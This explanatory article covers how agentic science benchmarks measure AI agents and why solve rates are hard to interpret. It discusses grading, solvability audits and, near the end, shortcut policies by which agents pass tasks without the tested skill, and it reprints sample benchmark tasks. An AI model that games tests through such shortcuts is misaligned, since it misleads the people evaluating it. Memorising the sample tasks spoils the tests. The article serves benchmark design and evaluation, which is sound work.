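# How benchmarks for AI agents on multi-turn scientific tasks measure capability, and what low solve rates show

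## What is an agentic science benchmark, and what does its solve rate count?

An agentic science benchmark is a set of scientific problems with checkable answers, which researchers give to an AI system that can act before it answers. The system works over many steps with limited resources, and might order simulated experiments, request laboratory measurements, analyze raw data or run specialist software. A grading procedure then passes or fails the attempt, and the solve rate is the share of attempts that pass.

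Earlier AI evaluation relied mostly on question sets, where a model gave one reply to each question. The newer tests are harder. On two large benchmarks from the second half of 2026, the best systems completed about a seventh and about a fifth of the tasks. These solve rates depend on a good deal besides the model, and explaining what else affects them requires terms for the parts of the test.

### The parts of a test

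An *agent* is a language model running in a loop where it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Each pass through the loop is a *turn*. The *scaffold* (some papers write "harness") is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and the loop. An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction to the final answer.

Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, give the loop a compact form. At turn $t$ the agent has a history

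$$h_t=(a_0,o_0,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})$$

of its own actions $a$ and the observations $o$ that came back. It picks the next action $a_t$ in the light of that history, the environment returns $o_t$, and the episode stops after a final action or after a maximum of $T$ turns. Every later choice rests on the history, so one early misreading can spoil the rest of an episode.

The *grader* decides whether the episode passes. It may be a program, a written rubric, a second language model acting as judge, or a mix of these. A *reference solver* is a program or written solution that completes the task, proving that it can be solved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends one for every task, partly because a known good answer can be used to test the grader.

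Two kinds of limit apply to an episode. The *experiment budget* caps the measurements an agent may request. It is part of the scientific problem, since a real laboratory also has to choose what to measure. *SMDD-Bench* (2026), a test of drug design, allows an agent 8 calls to one program that predicts how a candidate molecule will behave and 15 calls to another, and treats each call like a laboratory experiment. The *compute budget* caps tokens, turns, time or money, and is a condition of the test. In *EurekaBench* (2026), where agents look for the mechanism behind a scientific observation, each run gets one H100 graphics processor, 1,000 iterations and 4 hours. The two limits can overlap, because a cap on iterations also limits how many experiments an agent can run.

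The word "oracle" has two meanings in this literature. In SMDD-Bench, the oracle answers queries, and an *oracle call* is one counted request for a measurement or score that the agent cannot compute itself. Elsewhere, the oracle is whatever solves the task. Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, list "oracle and no-op runs" among their checks, meaning a run of the reference solver and a run of an agent that does nothing. Chandra and colleagues mean worked answers when they write that their method needs no "oracle solutions". Readers should check which meaning applies in phrases such as "oracle budget", which concerns what the agent may ask, and "oracle pass rate", which concerns whether the task can be done. Using "oracle call" for the query and "reference solver" for the program avoids the confusion.

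### One episode, step by step

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds whose physics departs from our own. In one of them attraction dies away exponentially with distance. Another contains ten invisible masses, and in a third the force swings between attraction and repulsion as time passes. A simulator moves the particles, and the force that particle $b$ exerts on particle $a$ has the form

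$$\mathbf{F}=f(d,\,q_a,\,q_b,\,t)\;\mathbf{u}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two particles, $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction along the line between them, $q_a$ and $q_b$ are their charges (any properties that set how strongly a particle exerts or feels the force) and $t$ is time. The agent must find the function $f$. It learns from its instructions that the laws may differ from ours and how to format an experiment, but it gets no hint of the law or of any hidden particles.

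An episode has at most 16 rounds. In a round, the agent specifies the starting positions, velocities and charges of test particles and the times at which to measure them. The simulator returns positions and velocities at those times, with random noise on the positions. The agent can also write down a candidate law and ask for a least-squares fit of the law's free parameters to the data so far. When it chooses to stop, or when the rounds run out, it submits a Python function that implements the law, along with a short explanation in plain language.

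Wiemann and colleagues show two episodes by the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in the world with the oscillating force, differing only in the random seed. Both began with a broad sweep of positions and times. In the first episode, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities rose and fell, so it measured over much longer times in round 2. It concluded in round 3 that the force depends explicitly on time, checked this with a fit, and submitted a correct law after round 4. In the second episode, the agent guessed from the early motion that the force falls off as $1/r$, which is correct but leaves out the oscillation. It then measured at short times, when the oscillation does not show. A fitting request returned an error in round 3. The agent moved to still shorter times in round 4 and confidently submitted its static $1/r$ law after round 5.

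Grading has two parts, and an episode must clear both. The grader first refits the law's free parameters (five at most) to data the agent collected, then runs the law on test particles that the agent never saw, this time without noise. The error is the mean squared distance between predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true trajectories so that worlds with large and small motions are comparable:

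$$E=\frac{\text{mean}\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(\mathbf{x})}<0.1 .$$

For the second part, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric that human experts wrote. The designers rescale this score to run from 0 to 1, and the episode needs at least 0.9. In the world with the exponentially fading force, full marks require the agent to describe the fading, put its length scale between roughly 1 and 4 (the true value is 2), and state correctly what the two adjustable particle properties do. An explanation that offers a plain power law instead earns at most 6 out of 10.

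An episode can fail on the second part alone. In one printed episode, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B submitted an inverse-square law for a world whose force decays more slowly. The law predicted the test particles with a mean squared error of 0.0005, well within the first threshold, but the judge gave the explanation 0.5 and the episode failed. One can defend that verdict because a law of the wrong form may fail at distances nobody tested, or object that the test particles should have exposed the difference. Wiemann and colleagues concede that both cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

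The headline result is that the strongest agents pass about half of the worlds. This result uses *pass@5*, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes. The stricter *pass^5* is the chance that all five pass. Eleven models made five attempts at each of the 22 worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 worlds at least once, and GPT-5.5 passed 8. On a single attempt, Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 21.7%. No other model passed more than two worlds in five attempts, and four models passed none.

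The designers also ran a version that set the particles' starting conditions at random instead of letting the agent choose them. Both leading models did worse in this version, so part of their score comes from choosing good experiments. The change made little difference for the open-weight models. All these figures date from May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

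### The main kinds of benchmark

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) sorts science benchmarks by how much of the method the agent designs for itself and how closely its environment resembles a real laboratory. A simulated world such as DiscoverPhysics can return a result for any request, but the results follow rules that someone wrote. Five of the six campaigns in Autonomous Science Bench instead replay real laboratory data, so the agent can obtain only measurements that somebody has already made.

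Wan and Zhu tried to get the advantages of both with a "twin" of a real laboratory. A second AI agent holds the laboratory's full records, and the tested agent describes an experiment to it in ordinary language. If the laboratory once ran that experiment, the twin returns the recorded result. If not, it runs small programs that the designers fitted to the laboratory's data, which work only for settings close to those in the data. The drawback is that the environment contains a language model, which can make mistakes. When Wan and Zhu replayed requests that the real laboratories had made, the twin's replies deviated from the record 2% of the time, compared with 41% for a language model that had seen only the task description.

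Other benchmarks involve no new laboratory measurements. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies in computational biology, an average of 67 gigabytes per task, along with the research objective and guidance on method. The agents had to produce the tables and other data files that the original scientists had derived. An average attempt took 6.8 hours, 695 turns and 102 million tokens. Because the instructions name the methods, a good score is evidence that an agent can carry out an analysis, but little evidence that it could have planned one.

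Some benchmarks test whether an agent can reproduce a published experiment. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) gives the agent a paper, a specification of the experiment to reproduce, and the field's scientific software, such as an antenna or chemical structure simulator. The agent must submit a workflow that runs. The evaluators then delete the workflow's outputs, rerun it from scratch, and score only the new results. This task is more demanding than the one in CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents rerun code already released with the papers.

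In multi-file workflows, the objective and data are fixed, and the difficulty is in producing all the required outputs. The Apodex Team's *FrontierChallenge* (2026) has 97 public tasks of this kind, from quantum chemistry to life science. Each task lists its required outputs, which can include a report, tables, figures, simulation results and working code, and these must be consistent with one another.

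The best published results look comparable until one asks what each of them counts.

| Kind | Example | What the headline number counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | Wiemann and colleagues | Worlds passed at least once in five episodes | 50% of 22 worlds |
| Replayed laboratory data | Wen and Liu | Episodes that clear two thresholds | 72% of 18 episodes |
| Twin of a laboratory | Wan and Zhu | Mean score over tasks, with 0 for any report that misses a core item | 45.0 out of 100 |
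| Analysis of real datasets | Koch and colleagues | Share of requested files that match the published ones, averaged over tasks | 48% |
| Reproduction of papers | *PAPERBENCHX* | Tasks that score above 0.9 out of 1 | 14% of 93 tasks |
| Multi-file workflows | *FrontierChallenge* | Tasks that score at least 99.9 out of 100 | 20.6% of 97 tasks |

The figures for the laboratory twin and for the analysis of datasets give credit for parts of a task, so they are not strictly solve rates. The 48% in BixBench3 is not the share of studies that an agent completed. The table also does not show that reproducing a paper is harder than discovering a law of physics, because the 14% comes from one attempt per task and the 50% from the best of five.

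### What the solve rate belongs to

Written out in full, the solve rate is

$$R(M,S,B,G,T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}G_i(e_{ij}).$$

Here $T$ is the set of tasks, $n$ is the number of attempts at each, and $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th episode on task $i$ by model $M$ in scaffold $S$ under budgets $B$. The grader $G_i$ returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Headlines usually mention only $M$. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. Wen and Liu write that their scores measure "agent-model configurations, not models alone".

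A scaffold can raise an agent's score without changing the model's weights. Chandra and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 in two of the DiscoverPhysics worlds, with and without a scaffold that keeps notes. After each batch of practice episodes, another model call condenses what worked and what went wrong into a short list of skills, and the most useful skills are added to the prompt for later episodes. With the scaffold, the mean explanation score rose from 0.580 to 0.916 in one world and from 0.516 to 0.853 in the other.

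This comparison changed more than the software, because the second agent had notes from earlier episodes in the same world and had in effect seen more experiments. But extra experience does not explain the whole difference. In the first world, a scaffold that only retrieved records of past episodes scored 0.580, no better than the model by itself. The scaffold made less difference in FrontierChallenge, where the model Apodex 1.1 completed 10 of the 97 tasks in the coding tool Claude Code and 12 in a scaffold that ran it as a team of agents.

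Scores also depend on the experiment and compute budgets. When Wan and Zhu removed the experiment budget, Claude Opus 5.5, which averages 40.2 with it, passed no tasks. This is reassuring because it means the model could not recall or guess the answers. They also found that a higher reasoning-effort setting raised scores. Wiemann and colleagues ran their two leading models at default effort and advise readers to treat the results as a lower bound.

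The grading rule can change which agent ranks first. On the eleven public worlds of DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 passed 64% of its episodes and Opus 4.7 passed 45% when only prediction error counted. Under the full rule, across all 22 worlds, Opus 4.7 leads. The different sets of worlds may explain part of the reversal, but GPT-5.5 also had the lowest prediction error across all 22. A laboratory that wants forecasts would therefore rank these two agents differently from one that wants explanations.

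A benchmark's score also depends on which tasks it includes. In BixBench3, the average score was 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 on tasks with more, so the same models would have scored lower overall if more of the tasks had exceeded 100 gigabytes.

An episode can fail because the agent had everything it needed but lacked the skill. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. The permitted experiments may not be enough to single out the right answer, or the budget may run out before the agent finds it. The pass rule may reject work that is nearly complete, the scaffold may lack a tool the task needs, or the grader may be wrong. The choice of tasks and the number of attempts determine how much these failures affect the solve rate.

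The failed episode in the oscillating world is fairly easy to attribute to the agent. Another run of the same model passed, so the permitted experiments could reveal the law. The agent stopped with eleven rounds left, so it had not run out of experiments. The error from the fitting tool may have deprived it of a useful warning, but the agent chose to keep measuring at ever shorter times. Few failures can be compared with a successful run in this way. In four of the eleven public worlds, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed all ten of their attempts, and we can't tell from those episodes alone whether the agents fell short or the permitted experiments could never have revealed the law.

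## How can a task be guaranteed to be solvable?

Designers try to make sure that a task can be solved before they publish it. "Solvable" can mean any of four things, from weak to strong:

1. A correct answer exists.
2. A reference solver produces an answer that the grader passes.
3. An agent could derive the answer from the information it may see.
4. An agent could derive the answer within its budget.

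A benchmark can contain tasks that no agent could solve except by luck, even if every task has a correct, accepted answer. A failure counts against the agent only if the agent could have found the answer with the information and budget it had.

### An answer that exists and passes

Someone needs to check that a task has a correct answer at all. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists examined problems from established question sets, with each problem going to an auditor who knew the subfield. The auditors first checked whether the problem was well posed and the reference solution correct. They dropped faulty questions from four of the sets and repaired what they could in two others, for example by adding a missing boundary condition. A boundary condition states what happens at the edge of a system. Without it, the same equation can have many solutions, so the question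 has no single right answer.

A program can prove that some tasks are solvable. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generates purchasing and manufacturing tasks for business software from a formal list of constraints and a goal, such as meeting every deadline at the lowest cost. The pipeline keeps a task only if a constraint solver finds a plan and proves it optimal. It kept 300 tasks and discarded 732. In 457 of the discarded cases the solver ran out of time, so some of those tasks may have been solvable, but discarding them does not make any of the remaining tasks unsolvable. Rana and Ivanov then replayed the optimal plans, which earned full marks on all 300 tasks, and ran an agent that does nothing, which earned zero on all 300. Frontier models reached the optimum in 17.4% of trials, and these checks show that the figure is not explained by tasks without solutions or by a grader that rejects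 optimal plans.

However, replaying the reference plan would not reveal a mistake in the specification. The instruction, the plan and the grader all come from that one specification, so the mistake would appear in all three and the plan would still pass. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that the specification can encode the wrong business logic.

Automatic generation of science tasks carries a different risk. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a judge decides whether the question and data support a well-defined answer, and agents revise the task until it is both verifiable and hard, meaning that test agents rarely solve it. But a subtle flaw in a task also makes test agents fail, so if the judge misses the flaw, the search for difficulty will tend to keep the flawed task.

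Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tasks in *CONTRACTBENCH* could be solved more thoroughly than most descriptions of "solvable" require. The 33 tasks test whether agents handle temporary credentials correctly. For example, a download link may work only for a short time and only if the agent copies it exactly. Each task comes from a template, and a random seed sets details such as the content of the credentials, the order of the resources and small variations in timing. Wang and colleagues ran each task's reference solver on ten seeds, under the same simulated clock as the agents, and all 330 runs passed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 77.8% of its 99 episodes.

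The ten seeds matter because a script that repeated one recorded answer would fail when the credentials changed. The shared clock shows that the right sequence of steps fits inside the deadlines. Wang and colleagues conclude that every task is "provably solvable", which is true in the sense that a passing sequence exists. The runs do not show that an agent could find it from the instruction and the server's replies, because whoever wrote the solver already knew the sequence.

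### What the reference solver may know

In *Good Benchmarks*, a guide based on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) describes a common fault: reference solutions that use information the agent doesn't have. One of his examples is an encryption task whose reference solution contains the key. The solution decrypts the message and passes the grader, which proves that the grader accepts the right message but is no evidence that an agent without the key could recover it. Any solver with the answer written into it likewise fails to show that the task can be solved.

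Bercovich therefore wants the reference solver to work as an agent would. If the task is to repair a broken system, the solver should run commands to diagnose the problem before fixing it, and use only information in the agent's environment. The task's author should also be able to describe a complete path from the instructions to the accepted answer, at the level of detail normal in the field.

Authors can easily create tasks without such a path. According to Bercovich, many start with a prompt that works and delete words until the models fail. Others build a task with an AI assistant and then remove pieces of the solution, with no evidence that anyone could reconstruct them. When the data are synthetic, the author generates them from a hypothesis and may not notice that the grader accepts only that hypothesis. Bercovich compares this to inventing a simple-looking cipher that only its inventor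 can read.

Many science benchmarks rely on synthetic data of this kind. For these benchmarks, the question of whether an agent could derive the answer can be stated precisely.

### Identifiability

Suppose that $w$ and $v$ are two possible hidden truths, such as two force laws, and that $P_w(y\mid a)$ is the probability of reading $y$ from experiment $a$ if $w$ is true. The two are indistinguishable if

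$$P_w(y\mid a)=P_v(y\mid a)\quad\text{for every permitted experiment } a \text{ and every reading } y.$$

A hidden truth is *identifiable* if no rival with a different answer is indistinguishable from it.

Clever planning cannot get around this condition. An agent chooses its first experiment before it has any data, so it makes each choice with the same probability under $w$ and under $v$. The readings then have the same distribution, so the second choice does too, and so on to the end of the episode. The agent therefore reaches any given conclusion equally often in both worlds, and if the two are equally likely, it names the right one half the time. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) also states the result for estimates. If the two laws lie a distance $\delta$ apart, any estimate is at least $\delta/2$ from one of them, and the worst-case mean squared error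 is at least $\delta^2/4$, regardless of model size or budget.

The running example is an object that circles a fixed center. Its inward acceleration is $1/r^2$ under one law, as in ordinary gravity, and $r$ under the other, as for an ideal spring. At radius 1 both equal 1, which is exactly what an object moving at speed 1 needs to stay on a circle of that radius. The two laws therefore produce the same orbit with the same timing, and nobody could distinguish them from a recording of it, however long or precise. If the experimenter instead releases the object from rest at radius 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Whether the laws are identifiable therefore depends on which experiments are permitted.

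A law that is identifiable in principle may still take too many experiments to identify. Yuan and Liu calculated how many releases an experimenter needs to choose between the two laws with a 1% chance of error, given a measurement noise of 0.1. Three releases are enough if the object is released from radius 2 and read at time 0.6. Reading at time 0.2 instead raises the number to 179. A release from radius 1, read at time 0.6, requires 679. At a release radius of about 1.03, both laws give the same reading at time 0.6, although the object moves differently on the way. Adding a second reading at time 0.3 makes the laws distinguishable in principle, but requires 22,772 releases.

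With a budget of 16 releases, an agent could solve this task only if it picked the good experiment. A bad choice would be the agent's fault, since the good experiment was available. A guarantee that the budget is large enough should therefore be based on the best permitted experiments, not typical ones.

Sometimes no experiment of the available kind will do. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, give an example from pharmacology. After a patient swallows a dose $D$ of a drug, a standard model gives its concentration in the blood as

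$$y(t)=\frac{F}{V}\cdot D\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-\mu}\,\bigl(e^{-\mu t}-e^{-\lambda t}\bigr).$$

Here $F$ is the fraction of the drug that reaches the blood, $V$ is the volume it spreads through, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates it. $F$ and $V$ affect the curve only through their ratio $F/V$, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Taking four times as many blood samples or sampling for 72 hours instead of 24 does not separate them. Injecting the drug into a vein makes it possible to separate them, because then $F=1$ by definition.

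Shetty and Braga-Neto wrote a program that detects such cases without using a language model. It builds the matrix of sensitivities $S_{ij}=\partial f_i/\partial\theta_j$, which records how much each predicted reading $f_i$ changes when each parameter $\theta_j$ changes slightly. If some combination of small parameter changes leaves every reading unchanged, the rank of the matrix falls below the number of parameters, and the program reports that combination. It then checks whether the combination would change the readings in any other experiment of the same kind. The program concludes that the data suffice, that a better experiment of the same kind would help, or that only a different kind of experiment would.

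The derivatives can make a parameter seem impossible to determine when it isn't. If the prediction is $b^3x^2$ and the true value of $b$ is 0, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero for every $x$, yet one good measurement would reveal $b$. The program therefore repeats the calculation at nearby parameter values and does not issue a certificate if the rank is higher there.

### A force law with two names

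DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated worlds, contains a case that one can work out by hand. Two of its public worlds have a "fractional" force. In ordinary two-dimensional gravity, the potential $\phi$ around a mass satisfies $-\nabla^2\phi=\text{source}$. The fractional version is

$$(-\nabla^2)^{\alpha}\phi=\text{source}.$$

To find the force, split the potential into waves. The operator $-\nabla^2$ multiplies a wave of wavenumber $k$ by $k^2$, so the fractional operator multiplies it by $k^{2\alpha}$. The potential of a point source therefore contains waves in proportion to $k^{-2\alpha}$, and for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 these add up, in two dimensions, to a potential proportional to $r^{2\alpha-2}$. The force is the slope of the potential:

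$$F\propto r^{-(3-2\alpha)}.$$

This is an ordinary power law with exponent $n=3-2\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$ it is the inverse-square law, and with $\alpha=0.75$ the force falls as $1/r^{1.5}$. Values of $\alpha$ in this range correspond one-to-one with values of $n$, so a fractional operator with $\alpha=0.5$ and an inverse-square force predict the same reading in every experiment. Shetty and Braga-Neto confirmed the algebra in both directions with symbolic software. In the benchmark's own simulator, the two versions of the force agree to within $2\times10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

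Yet in both worlds, only explanations that name the fractional operator earn the rubric's top marks, and "power law" ranks lower. An agent sees only how particles move, and nothing in those movements supports one name over the other, so it could name the operator only by guessing.

Wiemann and colleagues stress that a good theory does more than fit data, and they point out that physicists had the Lorentz transformations before Einstein found the principle behind them. They value such principles because they generalize beyond the original experiments. One could argue that the operator is likewise the deeper explanation, but in these two worlds it predicts nothing within the permitted experiments that the power law does not.

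The audit also shows that the rubric was wrong in the episode described earlier, in which Qwen3.5-397B-A17B submitted an accurate inverse-square law but failed on its explanation. The rubric for that world, one of the fractional ones, describes a force that "decays more slowly" than usual and gives a law with $\alpha=0.75$. According to Shetty and Braga-Neto, the simulator actually runs this world at $\alpha=0.5$, which makes the force exactly inverse-square, so it decays faster than the usual $1/r$ of two-dimensional gravity. The model's law therefore had the right form at every distance, and the grade can't be defended on the grounds that the law might fail at untested distances.

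### An audit of eleven worlds

Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the same test to all eleven public worlds, using the benchmark's simulator with its usual 5% noise. They listed every claim an explanation needs for top marks. For claims that give a constant within a tolerance, such as the distance over which a force fades, they calculated the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest standard error that any unbiased estimate could achieve from sixteen rounds of experiments. For claims that name a mechanism, they took the rival mechanism that loses marks under the rubric, fitted it to the true world across 65 permitted experiments, and checked whether the two differed by more than the noise in any of them.

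A world is "not identifiable" in their scheme if it has at least one top-band claim that no permitted experiment can settle. It is "resolvable" if an agent can settle every claim but needs something other than the benchmark's default experiment for some of them. It is "identifiable" if the default experiment is enough to settle them all.

They then compared the verdicts with published results for 13 models. Each cell in the comparison is one model's average over five attempts in one world. The last column of the table shows how many of the cells with accurate predictions (an error of at most 0.1) had an explanation score below the 0.9 needed to pass.

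| World | Verdict | Reason for the verdict | Best mean explanation score | Accurate cells that failed on explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional force, two particles | Not identifiable | Same as a power law | 0.48 | 11 of 11 |
| Fractional force, ring of particles | Not identifiable | Same as a power law | 0.70 | 4 of 4 |
| Extra dimension | Resolvable | 5 of 65 experiments reveal its size | 0.54 | 6 of 6 |
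| Two-dimensional gravity | Resolvable | A rival decay law also fits the default experiment | 1.00 | 3 of 7 |
| Exponentially fading force | Resolvable | The default experiment does not fix the fading distance | 1.00 | 5 of 9 |
| Expanding space | Identifiable | Default experiment suffices | 1.00 | 2 of 4 |
| Drift in one direction | Identifiable | Default experiment suffices | 0.90 | 0 of 0 |
| Oscillating force | Identifiable | Default experiment suffices | 0.92 | 2 of 4 |
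| Inverse-square force | Identifiable | Default experiment suffices | 0.98 | 1 of 1 |
| Invisible masses | Identifiable | Number of masses and strength of force are separable | 0.56 | 0 of 0 |
| Three kinds of particle | Unfinished | One rival fit did not finish | 0.94 | 0 of 1 |

In the two worlds that are not identifiable, all 15 accurate cells failed on the explanation, compared with 5 of 9 accurate cells in the identifiable worlds. Shetty and Braga-Neto had predicted this difference (one-sided Fisher test, $p=0.012$).

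The prediction follows from how the benchmark grades agents. The held-out test particles move in experiments the agent could have run itself, so a law that matches the truth in all permitted experiments also matches it on the test. Giving such a law the "wrong" name can lower an agent's explanation grade but can't raise its prediction error.

The $p$-value deserves less weight than the algebra because the test treats all 15 cells as independent, even though eleven come from a single world and the same models recur across worlds. The world with an extra dimension also shows that accurate models can fail without exception even when the answer is within reach. The fractional worlds are unfair because the two descriptions are equivalent, which would be true even if no model had ever attempted them. An agent that claims only what its experiments support can earn full marks in at most nine of the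 eleven public worlds. The audit did not cover the benchmark's eleven private worlds.

In four worlds, including the two fractional ones, no model's average explanation score reached 0.9, and according to the audit, the reasons differ between them. In the world with an extra dimension, the force changes from $1/r^2$ at short distances to $1/r$ at long ones, and an agent must find the distance at which this happens. The default experiment leaves a standard error of 1.19, above the rubric's tolerance of 0.30. A well-chosen experiment within the budget reduces it to 0.026, so the task was solvable.

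The fourth, the world with invisible masses, is the clearest case of failure by the agents. They see 25 particles, including five probes that they can place, but not the ten hidden particles that pull on the probes. The default experiment provides enough evidence to distinguish the number of hidden masses from the strength of their pull. No model predicted the motion accurately, and errors were larger than in any other world. In an episode that Wiemann and colleagues print, GPT-5.5 attributed the motion to a central trap and the pull of the visible particles. It never proposed hidden ones, and the judge gave it 2 out of 10. Shetty and Braga-Neto conclude that low scores here reflect capability. Their analysis rules out a lack of evidence as the cause, but not the scaffold or the reasoning effort.

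The auditors report several problems with their own work. They registered verdicts for nine worlds in advance and got seven right. They had expected two-dimensional gravity and the exponentially fading force to be identifiable with the default experiment, but neither was. They also predicted how the worlds would rank by best score, but the data did not support the ranking ($p=0.34$). They gave no verdict for the world with three kinds of particle because the computing container kept failing before the last rival fit could finish. They had seen the models' results before they began, so only the verdicts were blind. They tested the true laws only against rivals named in the rubrics, and left out some that the simulator cannot run.

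It is uncertain how common such worlds are elsewhere, but they seem much rarer in one other set. Shetty and Braga-Neto also checked ODEBench, a collection of differential equations used to test equation discovery. Of its 62 systems with unknown constants, 60 were identifiable from the first data an agent receives, and one more needed a single extra experiment. The last was an electrical circuit with three constants that affect its behavior only through two combinations, so no permitted experiment could separate them. This does not lower an agent's score, because the symbolic score used with ODEBench ignores the values of constants.

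### Guarantees for real data

An audit like this is possible because somebody wrote the law of each simulated world. Real biological data come with no such law, and published conclusions are a poor substitute. A 2011 study reported a genetic variant that predicts how patients respond to the diabetes drug metformin. A year later, another study found no such effect in people with pre-diabetes, and a pooled analysis of five groups of patients then found a weaker effect than the original. A benchmark that took its answer from one of these papers could mark a sound analysis wrong.

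Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark whose answers come from facts that do not depend on anyone's analysis of the data. The experts who wrote the questions asked, for example, which gene a laboratory had switched off in some of its samples, or which virus had infected a patient whose infection had been confirmed by a separate laboratory test. Such a question has a correct answer even if no human can find it. Agents may choose their own methods, install software and download reference data, and the grader checks only the final answer.

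Even when a fact is certain, the data may contain no evidence of it. Anthropic therefore required each author to submit a *validation notebook*, a worked analysis showing that the signal is present. The author already knows the answer when writing the notebook, which makes the task much easier than finding the answer. A notebook might show that the switched-off gene is less active in the altered samples without showing that it stands out from hundreds of other genes that also changed. In that case, other answers could fit the data as well as the correct one.

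The stronger evidence came from human experts, up to five of whom tried each question from scratch. A question counted as human-solvable if at least one of them answered it correctly, and 76 questions met that standard. Barring lucky guesses, at least one expert derived the answer to each of these questions from the data, but without an agent's limits on time and computation.

The panel could not solve another 27 questions. Anthropic says this could be because a question is broken, because the signal is not in the data, or because the question is solvable but people lack the knowledge to solve it. After reviewing the 27 again with additional experts, the team removed 4 (about one in seven) that were broken despite the validation notebooks, and kept 23, which brought the benchmark to 99 questions.

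Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the April 2026 results, had a solve rate of 30% on the remaining 23 questions, though many of the models' successes on these questions came in only one or two of five attempts. Deriving an answer proves that a question is solvable, but no number of failures proves that it is unsolvable. Anthropic acknowledges that when neither people nor models have solved a question, no one can be sure whether it is "impossible or just extraordinarily difficult".

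This uncertainty affects how to read the score. If 5 of the 23 questions had no answer in the data, the same performance would be a solve rate of about 38% on the other 18. Nobody knows how many questions lack an answer, and a rank calculation cannot determine this because no formula describes how switching off one gene changes thousands of measurements.

To reduce doubt about whether a task is solvable, Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instructions, such as the name of a suitable method, and seeing whether an agent then reaches an answer that the grader accepts. If it does, the difficulty was in choosing the approach. If it still fails, the task and the grader are worth checking. The hint has to be about method, because a hint that reveals part of the result may supply a fact that was missing from the data.

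## How do designers stop agents from passing without the skill?

An agent can sometimes pass a solvable task without the skill the designers want to test. It might guess from a short list of possible answers, remember the published result, look it up, or run a fixed routine that happens to work. A simple strategy of this kind is called a *shortcut policy*.

Shortcuts can account for much of a modest score. Suppose an agent properly solves a share $q$ of the tasks, and a shortcut passes a share $g$ of the rest. The solve rate is then

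$$R=q+(1-q)\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{R-g}{1-g}.$$

If a shortcut works 35% of the time, an agent with a 40% solve rate may be able to solve fewer than 8% of the tasks without it.

Failures are also hard to interpret when shortcuts work. In one campaign in Autonomous Science Bench, a set of laboratory tasks, agents search for magnetic alloys. The literature already points to a mix of half cobalt and half nickel. Wen and Liu found that picking the 64 compositions nearest to that mix, without looking at any results, finds 39 of the 60 best alloys in the pool. If the score only counted good alloys, an agent that explored more widely could fail where this rule passes.

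### An admission gate for every level

Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, tests for shortcuts before admitting a task. The suite has 27 families of generated tasks, with 178 difficulty levels in all. In one family the agent looks for a faulty resistor in a circuit, and in another for the buggy line of a program. Ten families simulate experiments in physics and chemistry. Every level goes through the same steps:

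1. A generator creates a hidden system and a text for the agent. The text gives the goal, the permitted experiments and the budget. It also spells out how the answer will be scored, with all tolerances, and what would end the episode early.
2. Filters remove instances whose answer the permitted experiments cannot settle.
3. Scripted policies attempt 64 development instances of the level, seeing only what an agent would see.
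4. Lorup admits the level only if the policies' success rates meet the limits in the table.
5. Models play other instances, which come from a secret key.

| Scripted policy | What it does | Limit | Result on admitted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solver | Keeps all hypotheses that fit the readings, runs the experiment that best separates them, and answers when one is left | At least 0.75 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
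| Strongest non-deductive policy | Follows a plausible method without deduction, such as probing in a fixed order | At most 0.25 | At most 0.19 |
| Each gated shortcut | Follows one habit, such as measuring only at the two safety limits or submitting another instance's answer | At most 0.35 | At most 0.33 |

Because the reference solver reads the same text as the agent, it can't depend on a hidden key, the fault that Bercovich warns about.

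In one published sample task, a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The agent must find out which of three variables (humidity, pressure and turbidity) directly affect growth. It receives a summary of 200 passive observations and is told that any direct effect on growth is at least 0.6 per unit. It may intervene four times, each time setting one variable to a chosen value in 20 new samples. In the hidden system, humidity affects pressure and pressure affects growth, while an unobserved factor affects both humidity and growth. A regression on the passive observations would therefore wrongly identify humidity as a direct cause, along with pressure.

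Interventions avoid this mistake. When the reference solver raised pressure from its average of 12.39 to 18.2, growth rose from 21.88 to 29.41, or about 1.3 per unit of pressure. When it raised humidity from 8.38 to 13.3, growth rose to 28.57, but pressure also rose, to 17.90. At that pressure, growth would be about 29.0 even if humidity had no direct effect. A direct effect would have moved growth by at least another $0.6\times4.92\approx3$, but no such shift appeared. Turbidity had no visible effect, so the solver correctly answered "pressure". The non-deductive policy for this family passed none of the 64 development instances at any of the three core levels.

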